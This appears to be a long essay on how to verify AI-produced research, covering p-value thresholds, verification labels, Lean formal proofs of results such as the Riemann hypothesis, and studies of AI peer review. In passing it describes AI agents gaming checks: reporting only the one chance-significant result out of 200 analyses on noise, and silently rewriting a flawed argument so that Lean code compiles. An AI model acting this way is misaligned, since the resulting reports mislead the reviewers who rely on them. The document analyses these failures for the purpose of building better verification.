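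Statistical thresholds are much easier to apply than markets. Replication Index proposes counting a published result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in 200 tries. Twardy reports that p-values help predict replication, though results don't replicate at the rates one would expect from their p-values. However, a threshold is easy to beat when it is used to screen AI-produced work. An agent that runs 200 independent analyses on pure noise will get one result below 0.005 on average, and can report only that one. Thresholds also can't screen mathematical proofs or most code, which have no p-values.

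Anomaly detection has less evidence behind it than markets or thresholds. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests calling in a person when an agent's results depart from expected patterns. Such a detector would produce scores that suit the two-stage model, since most items look normal and a few stand out. But a fabricated dataset and a real discovery can both look strange. Using anomalies to choose what to check would draw attention to unusual work, which would be overlooked if papers were rejected for being anomalous.

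### Labels for what someone has checked

*The Verification Bottleneck* also proposes labelling each claim by how deeply someone has verified it. Lei You's model gives a reason to do this. If reviewers publish what they checked, others can rely on those checks instead of repeating them.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* describes three levels of review. Every result would get automated checks for consistency and basic statistics, people would inspect random samples and anything flagged, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review. Labels for results checked at the middle level need careful wording. If reviewers check 100 random items from a batch of 10,000 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the batch is wrong. Almost 300 items could still be wrong, and readers couldn't tell from the label which ones.

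Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a layered check on AI output. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a website listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, mostly from other specialities, quickly cut these to 27 candidates, which experts then examined closely. Of the 200 answers the team could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Five of the 13 seemed to be new, at least in part.

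The agent is a year old, and current systems would make fewer mathematical mistakes, but the lesson about which checks are hardest is more lasting. The experts spent the most effort finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the agent had understood the problem as intended. Those searches reduced the count of new solutions from nine to five. A "proof checked" label would have been accurate for all 63 correct answers, even though 50 of them were mathematically worthless.

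*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not the agent's success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the agent found in the literature and some of the 700 problems weren't really open. The figures also don't measure how good the agent's checker was, because the mathematicians graded only the answers it had passed. Grading a random sample of the other 488 would have given some idea of how many good answers the checker rejected.

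A single scale of depth has a similar problem in the social sciences. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that tested published claims in several ways. When researchers reran the original analysis on the original data, 74% of 143 papers gave at least approximately the same result. When they collected new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated. The measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a claim that passes one test may well fail another. A list of the checks done on a claim would therefore be more useful than a grade.

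### Provisional status

Finally, *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes treating AI-produced claims as provisional, with explicit conditions for changing their status. Scientists already informally treat most new findings as provisional. With written conditions, readers could see what a claim still lacks, such as an independent replication or a search for earlier solutions.

Some AI mathematics projects already keep records like this. Feng and colleagues describe their labels as subject to revision, and note that people had announced AI-assisted solutions to three Erdős problems as new before finding them in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, rechecks the status of its entries. In one review, it removed two problems, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because an audit found a fault in the preprint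 that supposedly solved it. It also reclassified four open problems that had been solved during 2026. AI agents did much of the auditing, so keeping a status up to date need not take much human time.

Promotion is harder because it uses the same careful checks that were already scarce. In the worked example, 9,900 of the 10,000 papers would still be provisional at the end of the period, when the next 10,000 arrive. The label "provisional" would then apply to almost every paper, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Reviewers could wait to check a claim until someone wants to rely on it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends something similar, letting agents explore freely and concentrating human review on when the agents assert a result.

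Waiting to check claims is safe only if people notice when they are relying on unchecked ones. If an argument depends on five provisional claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. When a claim is no longer accepted, somebody has to find everything that depends on it, which is possible only if authors have recorded which earlier claims they used.

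## Proofs checked by computer, and what people still have to check

Long arguments are much safer as formal proofs, because the computer also checks every earlier result they use. Formal proof is therefore the strongest evidence that checking can grow as fast as production. People still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the one they meant to prove, and this has sped up far less.

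### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. de Moura (2025), who created it, explains it in slides with a small example about odd numbers. A similar example shows how the parts fit together:

1. **Definitions.** Someone tells Lean what "odd" means: *n* is odd if there is a whole number *m* such that *n* = 2*m* + 1. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics.
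2. **Statement.** The author writes the claim in Lean: if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd.
3. **Proof.** Since (2*m* + 1)² = 2(2*m*² + 2*m*) + 1, the number 2*m*² + 2*m* is the one the definition asks for. Authors usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a full proof with every step spelled out.
4. **Kernel.** A small program called the kernel goes through the full proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier theorems.

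The tactics, and any AI system that writes them, do not have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof wherever it came from. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, and it has not been perfect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a "soundness bug", a flaw that could let a false proof through. This is why programmers have written other kernels in other languages. As Hindustan Times explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

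Authors can also leave things unproved. The keyword "sorry" lets Lean compile a file with part of a proof missing, and an author can declare any statement an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so both gaps are easy to find. Nearly all of Mathlib depends on the same three standard axioms.

A wrong definition is harder to catch. If someone types 2*m* + 2 instead of 2*m* + 1 in the definition of "odd", the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd still has a proof, because the square of an even number is even. Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is about even numbers and uses the word "odd" for them.

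### The Riemann hypothesis

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean and, according to Understanding AI, no conventional paper. In a four-page note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. So no one, including him, could vouch for the proof from their own understanding of it.

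The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their statement goes through four criteria from Buzzard's blog. Sutherland (2026) details many of the machine checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The table shows who or what did each part and adds a fifth question that the criteria don't cover.

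| Question | What computers checked | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Nothing | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 modules (files of code) compiled without errors | Dozens of people repeated the build and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement | Volunteers wrote a separate file that isolates the statement |
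| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, and it uses only the three standard axioms | Programmers wrote the checkers |
| Why is the theorem true? | Nothing | Nobody could yet explain it |

One checker, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. The versions of con-leche and a related checker that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, but a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that both of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

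Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose model had also helped find the proof. This overlap matters little because Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with a computer that has about 50 GB of memory can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection, which reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly.

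Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the first row of the table. Every checker worked from the same Mathlib statement, so none of them would have detected a mistake in it, no matter how many different people wrote the checkers.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to contain a mistake. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The statement is one line long: if zeta of *s* is 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

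The zeta function needs a much longer definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib and using the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about prime numbers. That proof is a good test of the definition, because a badly wrong one would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove. Loeffler and Stoll also published the formal statement well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

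According to con-leche's logs, the full proof contains 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). A file with only the statements of Alpöge's five main theorems and the parts of Mathlib they depend on contains 51,692, or about 3.5% as many. Someone who trusts the checkers needs to worry only about the definitions in that smaller file, and mathematicians had been using Mathlib's definitions for years.

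### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one meant to be readable, at about 300,000 lines, and a compact one of about 76,000. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked the compact version by computer and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

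ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to delete unused code but could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Sernau instead had Claude unpack the definitions into one long flat proof, simplify it, and pack it up again, with new arguments for some parts. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine.

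AI agents may produce bulky proofs partly because they seldom delete anything. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine human projects in Lean and asked three AI agents to take the next step at each point. People were between 8 and 86 times as likely as the agents to remove a definition. At least 59% of each agent's changes to existing definitions were to ones containing a "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for missing code), compared with 19% of people's. However, the agents used older models and had very vague instructions, and the short proof shows that Claude can cut a great deal when asked.

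Rewriting a proof this drastically would be risky in prose, because each change could introduce an error that a referee might miss. In Lean, a computer can recheck the proof after every change. But Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter versions, and ITHome reports that no mathematician had read the proof all the way through.

### Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

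The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for this question because its statement was already in Mathlib and dozens of volunteers wanted to check the proof. Most AI-produced theorems have neither advantage. About 45% of the several hundred papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but according to Xena, nobody has yet systematically run the necessary tests on them. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" on one of these papers therefore knows much less than a reader of the Riemann certificate.

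OpenAI has retracted three papers from that release because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proof catches mistakes. Three papers picked at random from the release would all lack code about one time in six, and because these three share a sign error, they hardly count as separate failures.

A program called Comparator can do part of the checking. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file, a solution file, and a list of permitted axioms, and the program checks that the solution proves the challenge using only those axioms. A person still has to read the challenge, but it may be a page long even when the solution runs to millions of lines.

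People also have to check any extra axioms that a proof assumes. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but assumes three additional axioms, each meant to restate a theorem from the literature. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem, because an axiom slightly stronger than the theorem could make a false result provable.

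A theorem's author is often the best person to check its formal version, because they know what the theorem should say and can compare the two quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions. When an AI system produces the theorem, the definitions and the formal version, there may be nobody who had a particular meaning in mind, and a reader has to work out whether the statement is worth proving at all. Most of the correct answers that Google DeepMind's agent gave to Erdős's problems failed at this point.

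People have to make many more of these comparisons to check a whole library. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is some 2,000 lines per page. Later results in a library build on earlier definitions, so one bad definition can undermine every result that depends on it while every file still compiles.

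Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalisation effort but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Successful compilation doesn't show that a library is good, so its growth still depends partly on how fast people can review definitions.

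### Does the prose proof match the formal one?

When a Lean proof comes with a prose version, most mathematicians will read the prose and assume that the code confirms it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this assumption can be wrong. They start with a simple example, the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's kernel accepted the code, but the prose proof was still wrong.

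This happens because an AI system required to produce code that compiles can succeed by repairing or replacing the argument. The test doesn't reward it for keeping the original reasoning, and if the original is wrong, it has to change something to succeed.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution contains the same kind of mismatch. One lemma bounds the derivatives of the solution to an equation that includes a known function *F*. The prose version bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper states.

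The difference comes from how each version adds up the simple waves that make up the solution. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, where |*k*| is the size of the wave's frequency, and taking *m* derivatives can add *m* more such factors. If *F* has *m* + 4 derivatives, the wave shrinks by *m* + 4 factors, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3. These terms have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, so the prose argument works as long as its estimate of the factor from solving the equation is right. The Lean proof relies on a general result that needs a fourth power, so it uses one more derivative.

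In their other main example, the prose version bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the difference between two fluid flows. The Lean version also uses the gradient of that difference and derives its bound differently, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues say they are not calling OpenAI's prose proof wrong, and the theorem stands either way. But the mismatch matters to people who want to use the argument. A mathematician who borrows the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives for another problem is relying on a statement that no computer has checked, even though the paper comes with a verified proof. Whether the prose matches the code therefore matters much more for understanding a result than for knowing that it is true.

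They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result rules out a perfect translator but has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose ambiguities referees resolve all the time. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to check that translation too.

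AI can help find these discrepancies. ChatGPT pointed out the missing derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds, although its users had told it which lemma to look at. Confirming such discrepancies by hand was "delicate and highly time consuming". Bastounis and colleagues recommend that prose proofs get the same peer review as before, whether or not they come with Lean code. Anyone who wants to rely on the prose then depends again on how fast people can check it.

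### What the Yang–Mills committee added

OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined also passed a computer check, but the five outside experts still spent weeks on it before accepting it. One reason to want such a committee is that the statement is much less clear-cut than the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, asks for a quantum theory with properties "at least as strong as" those in certain earlier works. Lean can check that a mathematical object has a list of properties, but specialists have to judge whether those properties make it the theory that physicists mean. The result covers only half of the prize problem, since it does not settle the "mass gap", a claim about the lightest particles in the theory.

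The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). No proof checker could have made this criticism, because a formal proof records which theorems it uses but not whose ideas led to them. Readers need that history to find the papers that explain the approach, and the people who wrote those papers are probably best placed to explain the new proof.

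One of the most famous problems in physics justifies several weeks of work by five experts, but nobody could do the same for each of the hundreds of other results that OpenAI released in October.

### How far formal checking reaches

The method works wherever someone can write down completely what makes a piece of work correct, which includes some software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used tools to convert cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean. Libraries of formal definitions supplied the mathematical description of what the code should do. AI systems wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them, so an AI error could not make a false proof pass. People still had to trust that the conversion from Rust was faithful and that the description covered everything that matters, the same two worries as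 in mathematics.

Mehta mentions that engineers use formal verification on chip designs, and that French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The benefits software is near the limit of what formal verification can check. The law specifies who receives how much, so a proof can show that the program follows those rules. No proof about the program can show whether the payments are high enough to keep children out of poverty, because that depends on how families live.

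Most knowledge can't be established by formal proof alone. In a drug trial, a computer could verify every step of the statistical calculation without detecting that a clinic had recorded the wrong doses, or that the patients were healthier than the people who will take the drug. A historian who argues that a letter is a forgery has to weigh the paper, the handwriting and the motives of possible forgers, and another historian can weigh them differently without making a logical error. Someone could write the argument in Lean by turning each piece of evidence into an axiom, but the whole dispute would then be about whether to accept the axioms.

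## How well AI reviews research

When nobody can write a claim in Lean, somebody competent has to read the work for mistakes. AI reviewers, which are language models instructed to write referee reports, could do much of this reading. At the AAAI-26 conference, Biswas and colleagues generated reviews of all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Journals could therefore have as many AI reviews as they want, but these only add to review capacity if they are good enough to rely on.

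### Better than well-paid experts

The strongest evidence for AI review comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. In a survey of 74 authors, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once with web search and a prompt written for AI.

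GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the reviews with their authorship hidden. It chose the AI review in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington also found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and incorrect claims were about a third as common in them as in the human reviews.

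The perfect score from GPT-5.5 is less impressive than it looks, because language models tend to prefer text written by other language models. King and Worthington tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and report that AI won however they analysed the data. The editors' verdict doesn't have this problem, but the editors saw only ten pairs of reviews. If each editor ranked all ten, 87% means 26 of 30 choices. The result was unwelcome to King, who had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing and now says rapidPeer will have to change what it does.

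The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, accepts that AI won on basically every measure in King and Worthington's study, but thinks their paper claims too much. There are good grounds for this criticism, because King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one. rapidPeer also asks its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal, so the study compares advice to authors and doesn't test whether AI or humans would choose better papers.

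Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses about the AAAI-26 reviews from authors and committee members, who rated the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that respondents hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three because they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own, and made slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

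Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Responding was voluntary, and authors sent in 2,500 responses about human reviews but only 575 about AI reviews, so the ratings of human and AI reviews may come from rather different groups of authors. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

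Someone who rates a review may not know which errors it missed. Researchers can measure how many errors AI reviewers miss by giving them papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), an early study that is still often quoted, tested models on published papers with errors serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched a known error. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models have done much better on later tests.

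These later tests use planted errors. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues gave 15 models the material from a 2008 study of human reviewers.

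| Papers | Errors | Best AI reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers (2025 test) | Real | o3 | 21% |
| AAAI-25 papers | 783 planted | The AAAI-26 review system | 64% |
| Ten psychology papers | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Three reports of clinical trials | Planted | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |

The scores can't be compared directly, because they depend heavily on how hard the errors are to find. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made it harder, partly by deleting text instead of adding mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make by accident.

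In the 2008 study, 607 human reviewers found 27% of the errors in the clinical trial reports, while even the weakest of Rust's 15 models found more than half. But nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper, whereas a model keeps looking. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair for this reason. The models' best score rose to 99% on 58 trials published in 2026, so they probably didn't succeed just because they had seen the 2008 material in training.

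Litvak also found that a good review can miss many errors. Claude Opus 4.8, which beat rapidPeer's experts, caught only 52 of the 100 errors. Running the same model again found nothing new, but combining different systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, because selective reporting can make a chance result look like a discovery.

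Finding more errors also meant making more comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were correct, since the papers already had flaws before he added any. An editor would need to know, because someone has to read all 51 comments on a paper and decide which ones the author must address.

### How often the criticisms are right

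In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Each AI reviewer could open the paper's supplementary files and code, search the web, and make up to five criticisms. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant enough to improve the paper, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

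| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct points tended to matter more. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human on all three standards was statistically significant. The prompt helped the AI reviewers somewhat by telling them to support every point with quotations, whereas the human reviewers had written ordinary reports for the journal.

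Roughly one in six AI criticisms was wrong or unclear. In their written comments, the scientists most often complained that AI lacked knowledge of a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal. AI reviews also listed things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper had an equation for doing so.

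AI reviewers did tedious checks that people skip. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's description of its method with the submitted code and found that the two differed, so readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

### Why two journal studies disagree

Two comparisons published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about AI reviews of journal manuscripts. One, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, studied 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. According to King and Worthington's summary, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

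*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half and rejected the rest. The researchers rewrote all 118 reviews in one format so that two editors could score them without knowing who had written which. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

Both results can be right, because the range of points a review covers is different from how highly an editor rates it. A report with four clear and relevant criticisms might score almost full marks for focus and precision, while a longer and messier one covers more of the paper's problems. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, also used an editor's ratings, in an early comparison at *The BMJ*, which has the same publisher as *BMJ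 Open*. The editor rated the AI reviews higher, with an average of 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.7 for human reviewers. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the age of the model can't fully explain why ChatGPT did badly in the *BMJ Open* study. However, the ratings cover only five of a planned 200 submissions so far.

In the cardiology study, AI's recommendation also matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the human reviewers' majority recommendation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tossing a coin would have matched about 50%. The comparison favours the human reviewers, since the editors presumably read their reports before deciding. It also leaves out eight manuscripts on which the human reviewers were evenly split.

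Matching an editor's decision is a doubtful goal because human reviewers often disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement with editors also depends a good deal on the model. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on ophthalmology manuscripts and found that both avoided strong recommendations. By contrast, the AI reviewers in the cardiology study recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews.

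### Errors are easier to judge than importance

In the written comments on AAAI's pilot, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact badly. AAAI's system also did worse on significance when tested with planted errors. It found 76% of the errors that made a paper technically incorrect, but only 45% of those that concerned its significance.

The system reviewed each paper in stages, and the stage that checked significance caught 53% of the significance errors. The system then left out some of these when it combined its findings into one review, so it had detected them but hadn't rated them important enough to keep.

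Kim and colleagues' finding that AI raises more significant criticisms doesn't contradict this, because they call a criticism significant if addressing it would improve the paper. An AI reviewer can suggest excellent improvements to a paper that hardly anyone needs to read.

People don't agree about importance very well either. When two of Kim's scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance (rated on a three-point scale) only 60% of the time. This makes it hard to test whether an AI reviewer has picked out the important papers, because researchers have no standard as firm as the known answer to a planted error.

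QED, an AI tool for reviewing biology preprints, scored 57,455 of them for originality and validity without seeing who wrote them, according to The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*. Among nearly 3,000 preprints that journals had since published, those with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. This evidence comes from the company that makes QED, and a journal's rank mostly reflects the opinions of earlier editors and reviewers. The evidence would be more convincing if the scores predicted which findings other scientists were still building on five years later.

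For now, editors would gain most by using AI to look for errors and saving their specialists' time for questions of importance.

### When every reviewer makes the same points

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of these pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

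The gap is partly due to length. AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and human reviews about nine, so a single match raises the percentage more between two AI reviews. But 21% still means three or four matching pairs between two AI reviews, while two human reviews had two or three.

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reduces the variety of points only slightly. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a given human review, and a second human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI's points appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Replacing the whole panel would be much worse for authors, because three AI reviewers together criticised 83% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

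Litvak's experiment is somewhat reassuring because models from different companies caught different errors. An editor who wants several AI reviews should therefore use models from several companies, although these can still share blind spots. Some sameness may also be welcome, since authors would prefer decisions that don't depend on which reviewer was available. In the cardiology study, AI and human reviewers agreed more often on whether to publish than two human reviewers did, which Zancanaro and colleagues see as a reduction in noise.

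AI review is a greater worry for unorthodox work. King and Worthington cite studies showing that AI leans towards conventional and majority ideas, and warn that AI reviews could push whole fields in that direction. Musgrave describes a more political version of this fear, in which journals would write their current standards into the prompts for their AI reviewers, keeping the dominant views in place. Human reviewers have biases too, but they retire, and their successors often disagree with them.

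### Who answers for an AI review

Times Higher Education's opinion article *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that peer review is a conversation between people who care whether a finding is true. An author can question a human reviewer and change their mind, whereas a language model has no stake in the answer. The article also warns that when a reviewer submits an AI draft with a few edits, nobody can tell where the person's responsibility ends.

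Human reviewers are usually anonymous, though, and rarely face consequences for a poor review. The editor makes the decision and can be held accountable for it whether the reports come from people or from AI. AAAI kept this arrangement by leaving scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews.

King and Worthington consider going further and dropping routine human reviews at some journals. The author would submit the paper with an AI review, written using the journal's official prompt, and a response to that review. An editor would then decide based on all three. This keeps a named person in charge, but it removes the specialist who would have known that the demand for more data from CERN was unreasonable. The author can object to a mistaken criticism, but the editor may not know enough to tell whether the author is right, and editors as busy as those at *Organization Science* would have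 little time to find out.

In 2025, ICLR tried having AI comment on reviews written by people. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this system that covered more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of them, and the revised reviews were clearer and more informative. In surveys and interviews, reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. Reviewers remain responsible for their reviews under this system, but it doesn't save them any time. CVPR, the computer-vision conference, banned language models from review writing in 2025 and said it could reject the papers of reviewers who broke the rule.

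Authors may also learn to write for an AI reviewer instead of for readers, which would make its reviews less reliable the more a journal depended on them.

### Cheaper review can attract more submissions

Even a reliable AI reviewer might not reduce the work left for people, because authors and programmers may respond by submitting more. The best evidence comes from software. In February 2025, GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot that comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers, who are volunteers or employees, still decide whether to accept each one.

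Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed 689 maintainers who started using Copilot and 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. After adopting Copilot, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total.

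Both people and automated accounts contributed to the increase, but only pull requests from automated accounts rose steadily throughout. Those from people jumped in the first month, then eventually fell below the level in the comparison group. They also became smaller, with about 14% fewer lines of new code. Copilot seemed to speed up decisions on people's work slightly, since the pull requests it had reviewed were 4% more likely to be accepted at any given moment than those it hadn't. For automated accounts, the pull requests it had reviewed were 21% less likely to be accepted at any given moment.

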